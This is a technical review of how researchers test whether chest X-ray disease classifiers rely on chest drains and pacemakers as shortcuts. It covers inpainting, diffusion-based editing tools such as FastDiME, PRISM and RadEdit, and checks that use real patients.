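Without the second network, LaMa often left a grey trace along the tube's path, and Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator, left glowing patches and texture that did not match the surrounding tissue. The second network reduced both faults but did not always remove them. Failures were most common when the first fill was poor or the mask was too thin to cover a long device. Jiang and colleagues recommend widening the mask before filling it.

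*PCXR-Copilot* retrains LaMa to remove devices from real intensive-care radiographs of children. A segmentation network draws the device masks, which had a Dice score of 77.8 per cent against human-drawn masks (twice the area the two masks share, divided by the sum of their areas). After inpainting, the average difference in brightness between the device regions and nearby tissue fell by 67 per cent, from 29.3 to 9.6 grey levels.

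Some of the remaining third may be anatomy, because many tubes and wires lie over the spine or the heart, which are brighter than the tissue beside them. Measuring how much would require a device-free image of the same child. The researchers did see residues in some images, particularly where the mask missed part of a thin device, where several devices overlapped in the lungs, and near the strong edges at the centre of the chest. A network that has learned to recognise drains may still respond to a faint line that a doctor can ignore.

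Both groups built their tools to clean images for viewing and measurement, not to test whether a classifier relies on devices. *PCXR-Copilot* comes closest to such a test. It calculates an index of fluid in the lungs from their average brightness, and the correlation between this index and the share of the lungs covered by devices fell from 0.126 to 0.049 when the software removed the devices first. Bright tubes raise the average brightness and therefore the index, so the fall shows that removing them helped somewhat. The remaining correlation could come from traces of the tubes, or from sicker children having both more fluid and more tubes.

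A tester can still use such a tool with the same control as for masking. The tester copies the device masks onto device-free radiographs, fills those regions too, and subtracts the resulting change in score from the change measured when real devices are removed. This corrects for the average effect of the fill, but not for traces that appear only where a real device has been.

### How a diffusion model edits an image

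Inpainting networks such as LaMa produce the fill in one pass. A diffusion model works in many small steps, and it can change an image without being given a mask. It learns by removing noise. During training, the software mixes a real image *x*₀ with random noise ε:

*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · ε

The number *a*ₜ falls from almost 1 towards 0 as the step *t* rises, so later steps contain less image and more noise. The network receives *x*ₜ and learns to estimate the noise in it. Rearranging the formula turns that estimate, ε̂, into an estimate of the clean image:

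*x̄*ₜ = (*x*ₜ − √(1 − *a*ₜ) · ε̂) / √*a*ₜ

For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 0.6, *a*ₜ is 0.64 and the noise is 0.5, the noisy pixel is 0.8 · 0.6 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.78. If the network estimates the noise as 0.4, the clean estimate is (0.78 − 0.24) / 0.8 = 0.675. The software reduces the error by removing a little noise, estimating again and repeating.

To edit a radiograph with a diffusion model, the software adds noise up to an intermediate step and then removes it. Too little noise leaves the drain in the image, while too much erases so much of the original that the result may show a different patient.

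Denoising alone does not steer the image towards one without the drain, so the software also needs guidance. This can come from a classifier that scores each intermediate image for the device, or from a written caption such as "without medical devices". To restrict the change to one region, at each step the software replaces everything outside that region with the same part of the original image, noised to the same level.

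Keeping an edit local can undo the change that guidance produced. Weng and colleagues used guided diffusion to change whether people in face photographs were smiling, and a classifier assigned the intended label to 99.8 per cent of the results. When they added a separate, unguided inpainting step to keep the changes local, the figure dropped to 64.0 per cent. The unguided step apparently filled the region to match the rest of the face, which often restored the original expression. An inpainting model trained on many images with drains could similarly restore a tube whose ends are still visible on either side of the gap. Training on device-free images, as Jiang and colleagues do, makes this less likely.

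### Changing the device or changing the diagnosis

Most research on counterfactual images of the chest aims to explain a classifier's diagnosis by showing how the radiograph would have to look for the classifier to give a different one. Any realistic change that moves the disease score serves this purpose, whereas a test of device reliance must change the device and leave the disease unaltered.

In *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2021) built one of these explainers for a DenseNet-121 they had trained on radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, another large public dataset. Their generator takes a radiograph and a target score, and produces a version that the classifier should give that score. Raising the target from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 gives a series of images in which, for instance, the heart gradually grows. The edits reversed the classifier's decision about an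 enlarged heart in 91 per cent of images, about fluid around the lung in 97 per cent and about fluid in the lungs in 98 per cent.

Generators of this kind tend to lose small or unusual details, and if a pacemaker vanished, the image would seem to show someone else. Singla and colleagues therefore tried to preserve devices. They trained a detector on 300 radiographs with boxes around pacemakers and other hardware, and penalised the generator if the detector's output changed between the original and a reconstruction. The penalty covers reconstructions made by reproducing the original directly or by editing it and then reversing the edit, but not the edited image itself.

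If the device is in both versions of the radiograph, the difference between them is blank at that point and cannot show whether the classifier relies on the device. This could be a large omission, since *RoentMod* (2025), which presents a tool that modifies real radiographs to expose shortcuts, warns that devices are often easier to identify than disease and can affect predictions more.

The editor preserved devices only some of the time. Among images in which the detector had found a pacemaker, it found one again in 52 per cent of the edited versions, compared with 40 per cent without the special penalty. For other hardware, the figures were 63 and 32 per cent. The detector was only 80 per cent accurate, so it may have missed some devices that were still there. The images that did lose their device do not show whether the model relied on it, because the editor also changed the heart or lungs,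 and any of these changes could have altered the score.

An explanation method that can change devices may hint that a classifier relies on them. In *PRISM*, Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) show a classifier-guided edit to an image of a patient with fluid around the lung. The edit failed to change the diseased area, yet the classifier called the result healthy. They attribute this to the classifier having linked the disease to the patient's device. This example is a reason to test for device reliance, but it does not measure the size of the device effect.

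### FastDiME step by step

FastDiME, the method from Weng and colleagues, uses guided diffusion to change the device in the radiograph. The method has three separate networks: a diffusion model that produces the images, a device classifier that guides the edit, and the disease model under test. The disease model is not used for editing, which avoids tailoring the edit to its weaknesses.

The device classifier is trained only on images of patients with a pneumothorax. If the training data also included healthy patients, the classifier could learn to detect drains partly from the pneumothorax, and edits guided by it would tend to remove both. When every patient has a pneumothorax, its presence can't distinguish those with drains from those without, although its size or the air under the skin still might. However, the classifier must also guide edits to images of healthy patients, which its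 training data didn't include.

To remove a drain, FastDiME proceeds as follows:

1. Add noise to the radiograph up to step 160 of 400.
2. Estimate the clean image *x̄*ₜ from the noisy one.
3. Calculate how each pixel of *x̄*ₜ should change to lower the device score while staying close to the original.
4. Remove a little noise, and shift the result in that direction.
5. Once half of the 160 steps are done, also compare *x̄*ₜ with the original, mark the pixels that differ most, and restore everything outside the marked area.
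6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no noise remains.

In step 3, the guidance is a gradient with two parts:

∇ = ∇*L*(device) + 50 · ∇*L*(distance)

The first part of the loss pushes the image towards "no drain", and the second penalises the sum of absolute differences from the original. Step 4 multiplies the gradient of this loss by the variance of the noise at that denoising step, then subtracts the result from the average image the diffusion model would otherwise have produced. Inserting a drain works the same way with the opposite target.

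FastDiME is faster because step 2 uses the direct estimate of the clean image. An older method, DiME, ran a complete denoising process at every step to get a clean image for the classifier, so doubling the number of steps quadrupled the work. On 1,000 face photographs, the direct estimate cut the time from about 12 hours to 46 minutes. The mask starts only halfway through because the direct estimate is blurred in the early steps, and the blur would make the whole image differ from the original.

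The mask in step 5 doesn't need a human outline, but it marks whatever the edit has changed, whether or not it is the device. If the edit has begun to alter the lung edge, the mask can include that too. The mask also extends beyond the changed area, because the software enlarges each marked pixel to a square of 21 by 21 pixels. On an image 224 pixels wide that spans 35 cm of the patient, this adds about 1.6 cm on every side, enough to include a lung edge 1 cm from the drain. For pacemakers, the mask reduced the average difference between original and edited images only from 0.108 to 0.090.

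A more serious weakness is that guidance stops once the device classifier's prediction changes. Weng and colleagues found that this caused most of the failed edits. The prediction may change while part of the tube is still visible, and the disease model may respond to what is left.

### The test on models with a known shortcut

To check whether the method detects reliance on a device, Weng and colleagues built the shortcut into the training data. For each of two tasks, they trained three ResNet-18 networks on sets in which 100, 75 or 50 per cent of the diseased patients had the device. At 50 per cent, the device carries no information about the disease. They then took a balanced test set, removed the device from every image that had it, inserted it into every image that didn't, and compared the predicted disease probabilities before and after.

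The published signed differences are the original image's score minus the edited image's score. The table reverses the sign for insertion, so both columns give the score with the device minus the score without it. All values are probabilities, not logits.

| Task | Diseased training images with device | Mean absolute difference | Device effect by removal | Device effect by insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
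| Enlarged heart, pacemaker (CheXpert) | 100% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Pneumothorax, drain (NIH) | 100% | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| | 75% | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

As expected, in both tasks, the more closely the device followed the disease in training, the more the swap changed the score. The AUROC values confirm that the models learned the planted shortcuts. Both fully biased models reached 0.98 on test images with the same pattern as the training set, but on the balanced test set the pacemaker model fell to 0.58 and the drain model to 0.65.

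AUROC on the edited images is much less useful. Swapping every device in a balanced set leaves the four combinations of disease and device equally common, so with perfect edits, a model that relied only on the device would score about the same as before. The fully biased drain model had an AUROC of 0.65 on both the original and edited images.

The absolute differences are hard to interpret individually. The drain model trained on a perfect shortcut had a difference of 0.13, almost the same as the 0.12 of the balanced pacemaker model, which had no shortcut to learn. A threshold of 0.1 would flag both models, and a threshold of 0.15 would flag neither. A hospital testing a single finished model has only one such number, without the two sister models to compare it with. It also can't borrow a threshold from another task, because balanced models had differences of 0.09 for rulers in skin images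 and 0.14 for smiles in face photographs.

### Why the balanced pacemaker model still moves

In the balanced pacemaker model, changes in opposite directions almost cancel. If the changes were normally distributed around zero, their average size of 0.12 would imply a standard deviation of 0.15. With about 194 test images in each half, the signed averages would then have a standard error of roughly 0.01, and neither would differ clearly from zero.

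Disturbance from the editing is probably the main cause. The pacemaker edits changed the images more than the drain edits did (an average difference of 0.090 against 0.055) and also moved the balanced model's scores more (0.12 against 0.03). This comparison is rough because the two tasks used different datasets and networks. The pacemaker models had only 1,395 training images, half as many as the drain models, and may be more sensitive to any change.

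Alternatively, the pacemaker may raise some scores and lower others. For example, a network could raise its score when a pacemaker appears beside a large heart and lower it when the heart is normal. These effects would cancel out in the published averages, which separate images by device but not by disease. Splitting the signed differences by disease status would reveal this particular pattern.

Subtracting 0.12 from the other models' values as a background level would be a mistake, because random disturbance adds very little to a large effect in one direction. If a pacemaker raised every score by 0.40 and the editing added noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, the mean absolute difference would still be 0.40. Subtracting 0.12 would leave 0.28 and understate the effect by almost a third. The signed averages are better for judging the two biased models. Measured by removal, the 75 per cent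 model has an effect of 0.14, clearly different from the balanced model's, even though their absolute differences (0.15 and 0.12) are close.

### Why removing drains changed so little

Inserting a drain raised the fully biased drain model's score by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. Because the shortcut was planted, the model is known to rely heavily on drains, yet a tester who had only removed them would have found little evidence of this.

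Removing drains barely changed the scores, and the 0.04 is not the result of large increases and decreases cancelling out. Half of the test images had a drain, so the overall mean absolute difference of 0.13 is the average of the values for removal and insertion, which therefore add up to 0.26. Insertion accounts for at least 0.22, since a mean absolute difference cannot be smaller than the signed one. This leaves at most about 0.04 for removal, or slightly more with rounding.

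Signs of disease that are enough for a positive prediction without the drain also cannot, on their own, explain why removal and insertion have different average effects. If each combination of disease and drain makes up a quarter of the test set, both edits compare images with and without a drain, in equal numbers of patients with and without the disease. With perfect edits and otherwise similar patients, the two average effects would be equal in size, in both probabilities and logits. The difference must therefore come from the edits, the labels or other differences between patients with and without drains.

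The evidence is strongest for incomplete removal. In a separate check on images that all contained the device, removing pacemakers changed the device score by an average of 0.76, but removing drains changed it by only 0.22. Either much of the drain was still visible, or the device classifier had not given the original images a high score. In both cases, the classifier was poorly suited to guiding drain removal.

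Probabilities near 1 change little when the logit changes, which could make an incomplete removal look even weaker. Suppose the model gives drained patients a logit of 4 and undrained patients a logit of −1, and each edit moves the logit by one. Removing a drain then lowers the probability by 0.03, from 0.98 to 0.95, while inserting one raises it by 0.23, from 0.27 to 0.50. These invented numbers come close to the published pattern, even though the two edits are equally strong in logits. Reporting the results in logits would show whether this had happened.

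Errors in the drain labels may contribute to the gap. Weng and colleagues used a network to label the patients without pneumothorax. They labelled an image as having a drain if the network's confidence was above 0.8, and as having none if it was below 0.01. The rule for absence is much stricter, so false labels are more likely among the "drain" images, and a falsely labelled image would have no drain to remove. But the network labelled only the "drain" images without pneumothorax, which are at most half of the total. If the device effect is similar in diseased and healthy patients, such errors could at most halve the effect, from 0.22 to 0.11. They could explain the whole gap only if nearly all the effect were in healthy patients.

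Patients with drains may also have other cues that keep the score high after the drain is removed from the image, such as a second tube or air under the skin. Insertion starts from patients who mostly lack these cues, so adding one drain can change the score more. This difference would be genuine model behaviour, and it would mean that removal and insertion measure slightly different things.

The larger number might also partly reflect a small pneumothorax that the diffusion model added along with the drain, since it learned from hospital images in which the two often occur together. If the edit adds disease, the balanced model's score should rise, but it rose by only 0.02. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the balanced model had an AUROC of just 0.71 and might have missed a small pneumothorax.

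On balance, the insertion result is the better evidence about this model, and the 0.04 probably reflects the editing more than the model's reliance on drains. For pacemakers, removal had the larger effect (0.40 against 0.26), so neither insertion nor removal is generally the safer test.

### Removing devices with a written instruction

PRISM, the method of Kumar and colleagues, needs neither a device mask nor a device classifier. They fine-tuned the denoising network of Stable Diffusion on CheXpert. The dataset has no captions, so they wrote them from its labels, for instance "Chest X-ray showing Pleural Effusion, Support Devices". To remove the devices from a radiograph, the user replaces a caption that mentions medical devices with one for an image without them. The software adds noise to a compressed version of the radiograph, then removes the noise using the new caption as a guide.

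This is convenient, and some results are impressive. In one image, PRISM removed cables near the arm without altering the bone. But CheXpert's "support devices" label covers everything from ECG wires to pacemakers, so the network can't learn from it which word refers to which device. A test of drains alone would need more specific labels.

Without a mask, the generator processes the whole radiograph and can alter areas outside the device. For example, it garbles small text in the corners. When Kumar and colleagues passed images through the generator without requesting a change, a disease classifier's outputs hardly changed. This sham edit is a useful check on the reconstruction, but it doesn't test device removal. In one of their failed removals, the generator incorrectly rebuilt the anatomy behind several tubes. In another, the patient looked more female after the devices were removed. If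 a model's score depends on the patient's sex, such an edit changes the score for a reason unrelated to the device.

PRISM has also learned some of the correlations that a device test is meant to expose. When asked to remove an enlarged heart, it also removed the pacemaker but left other devices in place. When asked to remove fluid around the lung from a patient who had both conditions, it kept the pacemaker. If it made the opposite error and shrank the heart when asked to remove the pacemaker, a model that uses only the heart would appear to rely on pacemakers. It is unclear from the published examples how often PRISM makes this error.

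Kumar and colleagues checked their images with an EfficientNet classifier that had outputs for fluid around the lung, an enlarged heart, no finding and support devices. The most puzzling result is that this classifier still detected devices after PRISM had removed them. A second version, also trained on images edited by PRISM, correctly classified the devices as absent.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the original classifier was using the disease as a cue for devices, the reverse of the usual shortcut. Patients with fluid around the lung often have devices, so a network can learn to predict a device when it detects fluid, and the fluid was still in the image. The second classifier's training included edited images that broke the link between fluid and devices. Its accuracy on real test images was higher than the original's, at 0.88 versus 0.80 for fluid and 0.88 versus 0.86 for devices.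 This fits their explanation, although extra training images can improve a network for other reasons.

The edit may instead have left traces of the devices that the classifier detected but people did not notice. The success of the second version does not rule this out, because that version was trained on edited images labelled as having no devices. It could have learned to ignore the traces, or to treat the generator's texture as a sign that no device is present. If traces remain, PRISM's images would be unreliable for testing other models, which have not been trained on edited images.

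The published averages limit how common the problem can have been. Removing the devices changed the original classifier's prediction by 0.845 on average. If the predictions are probabilities and an output above 0.5 counts as detecting a device, the prediction can have changed by at most 0.5 for any image where the classifier still detected a device after removal. Even if the prediction changed by the full 1.0 for every other image, at most 31 per cent of the images could have been failures of this kind, so the original classifier responded to the removal in most images.

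Two further comparisons could distinguish between the explanations. The first would run the original classifier on real radiographs that show fluid but no devices. If it often reported devices in these images, that would support Kumar and colleagues' explanation, because the images are unedited. The second would remove devices from radiographs of patients without fluid or any other disease that commonly accompanies devices. If the classifier still detected devices, traces of the edit would be the more likely cause.

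## Removing the disease and keeping the device

Chest tubes are hard to erase completely, but a tester can keep the tube and erase the pneumothorax instead. The edited radiograph shows a tube over an expanded lung, as in a patient whose treatment has worked. A model that responds only to the lung should now give a negative result. If it still detects a pneumothorax, something else in the image is keeping its score high, most likely the tube.

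Four hypothetical models show which kinds of reliance this reverse test can detect. As before, "disease" and "drain" equal 1 when present and 0 when absent.

| Model | Formula for the logit | Pneumothorax and drain | Pneumothorax erased | Answer at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung only | −3 + 6 · disease | 3 | −3 | Negative |
| Additive | −3 + 4 · disease + 4 · drain | 5 | 1 | False positive |
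| Either cue is enough | −3 + 6 · max(disease, drain) | 3 | 3 | False positive |
| Both cues are needed | −3 + 6 · min(disease, drain) | 3 | −3 | Negative |

A model that reports pneumothorax when either the disease or a drain is present fails the reverse test, which removes the disease and keeps the drain. Erasing the drain from a diseased image would not reveal this reliance on the drain, because the model's score would not change. A model that needs both cues passes the reverse test, but it would miss every pneumothorax in a patient without a drain. Passing shows only that a drain alone is not enough to produce a positive result.

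### Real patients with a drain and no pneumothorax

Some hospitals have enough real images of this kind to run the test without editing any. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) used 3,062 radiographs from a Munich hospital, all taken with the patient lying on their back. Chest tubes were present in 293 of the 2,302 radiographs without a pneumothorax (13 per cent) and in 507 of the 677 with a pneumothorax on one side (75 per cent).

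Two of the networks they compared are most relevant here. Algorithm 1 learned from public images, and about half of its pneumothorax examples came with an outline of the collapsed lung's edge. Algorithm 2 had such an outline for every pneumothorax. With all controls included, Algorithm 1 had an AUROC of 0.767 for pneumothoraces with a tube and 0.601 for those without, a gap of 0.17. Algorithm 2 had AUROCs of 0.892 and 0.831, a gap of 0.06. The average of each pair, weighted by the share of patients with tubes, agrees with that network's overall AUROC (0.726 and 0.877), as it should if every comparison uses the same controls.

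The researchers then also split the controls by whether they had a tube. When the patients with pneumothorax had no tube and the controls did, Algorithm 1 could no longer distinguish the two groups, however large the pneumothorax. Algorithm 2 did significantly better in this comparison for pneumothoraces wider than 1 cm.

An overall AUROC easily hides this failure because it averages over controls as well as positives. Suppose a model ranks every pneumothorax above every control without a tube, but does no better than chance against controls with a tube. If 12.7 per cent of controls have a tube, the model's overall AUROC is still 0.873 · 1 + 0.127 · 0.5 = 0.94.

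With real images, the negative label may be wrong. Rueckel and colleagues warn that a patient with a tube can still have a small pneumothorax that is not visible on the radiograph. They doubt that an algorithm could detect it either, but if one did, its correct detection would count as a false alarm.

The comparison also does not show that the outlines made Algorithm 2 less dependent on tubes, because the two algorithms' training data differed. More than half of Algorithm 2's training images came from clinics that supplied no data for Algorithm 1. About 3 per cent came from the test hospital, and these included patients with and without tubes in both the diseased and the healthy group.

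Most collections contain far fewer real cases. *Curation of the CANDID-PTX Dataset with Free-Text Reports* (Feng, Azzollini and colleagues, 2025) describes 19,237 radiographs from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, on which annotators outlined pneumothoraces, acute rib fractures and chest tubes. Only about 1 per cent of the images show a chest tube without a pneumothorax. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used a test set drawn from CANDID-PTX that had 16 such images among 1,865. A classifier that got all 16 wrong would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

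### How RadEdit erases a pneumothorax

RadEdit creates the missing cases by editing radiographs. Its diffusion model was trained on 487,680 radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the NIH collection, together with their labels or summaries of their radiology reports, so a written caption can guide the edit. Because a caption alone could cause the drain to be removed too, RadEdit also takes an edit mask covering what should change (here the pneumothorax) and a keep mask covering what must stay the same (the drain). Pérez-García and colleagues widened both masks by a radius of 5 pixels because the annotators' outlines often left out the border.

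Before changing anything, the software encodes the original image *x*₀ in a form from which it can be rebuilt. It mixes the image with noise in the usual way, but makes a separate noisy version *x̂*ₜ for every step *t*, with fresh noise each time. The diffusion model can estimate from each noisy version what the next, slightly cleaner one should look like. Call that estimate μ(*x̂*ₜ). The software records how far it misses, in units of the noise σₜ that belongs to that step:

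*z*ₜ = (*x̂*ₜ₋₁ − μ(*x̂*ₜ)) / σₜ

Replaying the denoising with these stored corrections returns the original radiograph. The edit replays them too, but with a new caption, "No acute cardiopulmonary process", which is how radiologists commonly describe a normal image. Starting from the noisiest version, the software repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the noise twice, once with the caption (*e*₁) and once without it (*e*₀).
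2. Combine the two estimates, using the caption only inside the edit mask *m*: ε̂ = *e*₀ + *m* · 15 · (*e*₁ − *e*₀).
3. Calculate the next, cleaner image from ε̂ and the stored correction *z*ₜ.
4. Inside the keep mask, replace the result with the stored version *x̂*ₜ₋₁.

The factor of 15 amplifies the caption's effect. If the estimates at one point are 0.40 without the caption and 0.42 with it, the software uses 0.40 + 15 · 0.02 = 0.70 inside the edit mask and 0.40 outside it. The radiograph can still change slightly outside both masks, because the software holds only the keep mask area fixed. This lets the new lung tissue blend into its surroundings instead of stopping at a hard border.

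The two masks often overlap, because a drain for pneumothorax lies in the same space as the air. Step 4 comes last, so the keep mask takes precedence where they overlap. The software therefore preserves a narrow strip of the original image along the tube, including any dark air or lung edge within it.

The method edits a compressed version of the image with 64 by 64 cells, each representing 8 by 8 pixels. If the radiograph spans 35 cm, a cell is about 5.5 mm wide, not much less than a typical drain, so the masks can follow the drain only roughly. The finished image is reconstructed from the compressed version, so the drain may differ slightly from the original even where the keep mask protected it.

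### Discarding failed edits

Some edits fail, so Pérez-García and colleagues filter them with BioViL-T, a pair of networks that turn radiographs and report text into comparable lists of numbers. Let Δ*I* be the change in the image's numbers after the edit, and Δ*T* the change in the text's numbers when "Pneumothorax" becomes "No acute cardiopulmonary process". The score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

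*S* = (Δ*I* · Δ*T*) / (‖Δ*I*‖ ‖Δ*T*‖)

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and they discard edits below 0.2. This limit is lenient, since it allows an angle of up to 78 degrees. The score also ignores the size of the change, so an edit that removes half the pneumothorax could score as well as a complete removal if it moves the image's numbers in the right direction.

Pérez-García and colleagues caution that the filter depends on a network that may be biased. They do not report how many edits they discarded. That number would be useful because a filter that rejects most edits leaves an unusual selection of patients.

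To repeat the procedure, a tester can start from the released software, which *Model card for RadEdit* restricts to research and development. The tester also needs a dataset with outlines of both the disease and the drain, which is harder to obtain.

### From 93 per cent to 18

After filtering, 628 edited images remained according to the paper's text, or 629 according to its table and appendix, a difference too small to affect the result. Pérez-García and colleagues tested two models on these images. They trained the biased model, a ResNet-50, on CANDID-PTX, where drains and pneumothorax tend to occur together. They expected the other, a reference model, to rely much less on drains. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over five runs.

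| Model | Real CANDID-PTX test images | Edited images: drain, pneumothorax erased |
|---|---|---|
| Biased model | 93.3% ± 0.6 | 17.9% ± 3.7 |
| Reference model | 93.7% ± 1.3 | 81.7% ± 7.1 |

Every edited image is meant to be negative for pneumothorax, so accuracy on these images is the same as specificity. The biased model classified 82.1 per cent of them (about 516 of 628) as positive, and the reference model classified 18.3 per cent (about 115) as positive.

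The two columns measure different things, because accuracy on the real images also counts how often a model detects a true pneumothorax. The fall from 93.3 to 17.9 is therefore not a fall in specificity, though treating it as one probably introduces only a small error. If at least half of the real test images were negative, the biased model's specificity on them was at least 87 per cent, even if all its mistakes were false positives.

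Specificity also doesn't show how far individual scores moved. A drained patient whose probability fell from 0.99 to 0.55 counts as a false positive, just like one whose probability stayed at 0.99. Reporting the change in logits as well would distinguish the two.

The 16 real images could have provided an important check because nobody had edited them. Pérez-García and colleagues treat them as too few and give no separate result for them. Sixteen images can't give a precise estimate of specificity, but they are enough to confirm a drop this large. If the biased model had classified 3 of the 16 correctly, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for its specificity would be 4 to 46 per cent, well below the reference model's 82 per cent.

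The position of the drain may still differ between real and edited cases. According to the paper's appendix, doctors aim a drain towards the top of the chest to remove air and towards the bottom to remove fluid. Some of the 16 patients may have had a drain for fluid, whereas the edited images all come from patients with a pneumothorax. If a model has learned to respond to drains near the top, the edited images test that response better than the real ones.

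### Other reasons for a false positive

The biased model's prediction is still positive after most of the visible air has been removed, but this alone does not show that the drain is the reason.

Some of the disease may remain after the edit, either in the strip along the tube or in the anatomy outside the edit mask. A large pneumothorax compresses the lung and can push the heart towards the other side. RadEdit fills the air pocket with lung tissue but has no instruction to move the heart back. A model that had learned these signs could legitimately still classify the image as positive.

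The edit also leaves signs of treatment other than the drain, such as air under the skin, stitches, a breathing tube and the look of an image taken in bed, because they are mostly outside the air pocket. Any of them could keep the score high without the drain. Erasing the drain as well and scoring the image a third time would show how the drain affects the score in a lung without pneumothorax, provided the second edit removes the whole drain.

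Another possibility is that the model is responding to the editing. Generated lung tissue may have a texture or faint border that happens to raise the pneumothorax score. Pérez-García and colleagues argue against this, citing the reference model's much better performance on the same images as evidence that the edits are good.

### What the reference model can rule out

The argument works well against the idea that the edits mostly failed to remove the disease. The reference model is 93.7 per cent accurate overall at detecting real pneumothoraces in CANDID-PTX images, so it should detect a large one that was still there. Even if all 115 or so of the edited images it flagged still contained disease, the biased model flagged about 400 more. At least 63.8 per cent of the edited images (82.1 minus 18.3) were therefore flagged by the biased model but not by the reference model. The reference model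 could still have missed small remnants, such as the strip along the tube.

It is weaker against editing artefacts, because an artefact can affect one model and not another, and these two differ in almost every respect:

| | Biased model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | CANDID-PTX | SIIM-ACR, a public pneumothorax collection |
| Training labels | Pneumothorax present or absent | The same, plus outlines of the pneumothorax |
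| Network | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet U-Net, which also draws the outline |

The outlines could make the reference model less sensitive to anything that does not look like a lung edge, including generated texture. According to the main text of the first version of *RadEdit*, the reference model also learned to outline drains, which would train it to treat them as separate objects, but the appendix mentions only the pneumothorax.

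The choice of training data may also favour the reference model. The SIIM-ACR images that Rueckel and colleagues used all came from NIH ChestX-ray14, and RadEdit's diffusion model was trained partly on the NIH collection but not on CANDID-PTX. Pérez-García and colleagues suggest that when a diffusion model edits images from a source it wasn't trained on, the results look more like its own training images, although they saw only minor artefacts of this sort with RadEdit. If this happened here, the edited images may have resembled the reference model's training data more closely than the biased model's.

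Their COVID-19 experiment has a better-matched reference. The biased classifier had trained on positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so it could tell them apart by the marks and framing typical of each. The reference was also a ResNet-50 and had trained on the same positives, but with negatives from the same source as those positives. When the researchers erased the signs of COVID-19 from 2,774 images, the biased classifier's accuracy fell from 99.1 per cent on the real images to 5.5 per cent on the edited ones, while the reference's rose from 74.4 to 76.0 per cent. Because the models share a network type and positive training images, it is harder to argue that only the biased one was sensitive to the editing.

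The reference model for pneumothorax did worse on the edited images than on the real ones, which Pérez-García and colleagues attribute to some remaining reliance on drains. Rueckel and colleagues' results make this plausible, because training with outlines reduced their networks' dependence on tubes but did not remove it. But leftover disease or artefacts could also have caused the 18 per cent of false positives. If the reference model does rely slightly on drains, it is a poor baseline for measuring how much another model relies on them.

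A closer match for the biased model would be another ResNet-50 trained on CANDID-PTX without any of the patients with chest drains. It would be trained on images from the same hospital but could not learn the shortcut. Drains might affect its output in unexpected ways because its training images contained none, so it would supplement the existing reference rather than replace it.

Another control needs no second model. The tester applies the same edit to images of patients who have a pneumothorax but no drain, copying a drain-shaped keep mask onto each image to preserve a similar strip. If the biased model flags 75 per cent of these images, the edit explains most of its false positives. If it flags 10 per cent, most of the 82 per cent must come from the drain or something else drained patients share. The two groups should have pneumothoraces of similar size, because the edit leaves more of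 a larger one behind. Pérez-García and colleagues did not report this comparison.

### Adding disease instead: RoentMod

*RoentMod* instead adds one disease at a time to radiographs whose reports noted no abnormality, using a short written prompt and no mask. It then examines a model's scores for the diseases that were not added. If adding a lung mass also raises the score for a hernia, the model may be responding to general signs of illness.

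All four pretrained models in the study reacted this way. To compare models that score on different scales, the developers converted each score to a percentile of that model's scores for the whole dataset. In ElixrB, a large model from Google, adding other diseases affected the scores for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs the most, raising them by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+, another large model, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its other scores by 20 to 58 points.

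Some of these rises may be correct, because readers found an enlarged heart in many of the edited images. Two readers each reviewed 400 of the 800 images. They found an enlarged heart in 35 to 50 per cent of the images for most of the other prompts, and in 92 per cent when the prompt asked for fluid in the lungs. They judged 93 per cent of the images realistic, but the developers included no real radiographs for comparison and acknowledge that this may have raised the figure.

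*RoentMod* warned about devices but did not test them. No prompt asked for one, and pneumothorax was not among the diseases. The study also can't rule out that devices affected its own results, because the readers' form had columns for eight diseases but none for devices. If the generator had added a breathing tube along with the fluid, it would have been recorded only if a reader mentioned it in the notes.

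## Inserting synthetic devices

*RoentMod* adds diseases to healthy radiographs. A tester can instead add a device, to see whether the device alone raises a disease score. The tester takes a radiograph with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain, inserts a drain and runs the model on both versions. Any rise in the pneumothorax score measures the drain's effect in a healthy lung, provided that the inserted drain looks real and nothing else in the image has changed.

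Radiographs without drains are plentiful, and a tester who inserts a drain does not have to guess what anatomy lies behind it. However, it is difficult to make a synthetic drain convincing. If the model's score stays the same after the insertion, the model may ignore drains, or the synthetic one may lack the feature that the model responds to.

The result also depends on the starting images. A patient whose lung has re-expanded around a drain is often still in bed, while many healthy people are X-rayed standing up. Device-free images taken in bed are therefore closer to the cases in which a false alarm would occur.

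### Drawing, pasting or generating

Weng and colleagues cite earlier studies that added surgical pen marks or coloured patches to photographs of skin and measured how a model's confidence changed. They point out that adding such marks is much easier than adding a pacemaker to a radiograph.

Drawing a tube gives the tester the most control, because a program can vary its width, path and brightness one at a time and leave every pixel away from the tube unchanged. But a drawn tube may lack details that matter. *Generalization of Artificial Intelligence Models in Medical Imaging* (2022) describes a pneumothorax model that raised false alarms in some patients. The model's heat maps were brightest over the tips of pigtail catheters, thin drains that end in a curl. The heat maps do not prove that the tips caused the false alarms, and a tester could not check this by drawing only a plain line.

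Pasting a device from another radiograph keeps its real shape, including the tip. However, most drains come from patients with pneumothorax, so a rectangle cut out around one may bring the edge of a collapsed lung with it. A better method is to erase the device from the donor image by inpainting and transfer only the difference:

*x*′ = *x* + (*x*(donor) − *g*(donor))

Here *g*(donor) is the donor image after inpainting. Inpainting errors are copied along with the device, and the donor may differ from the recipient in size, sharpness or contrast.

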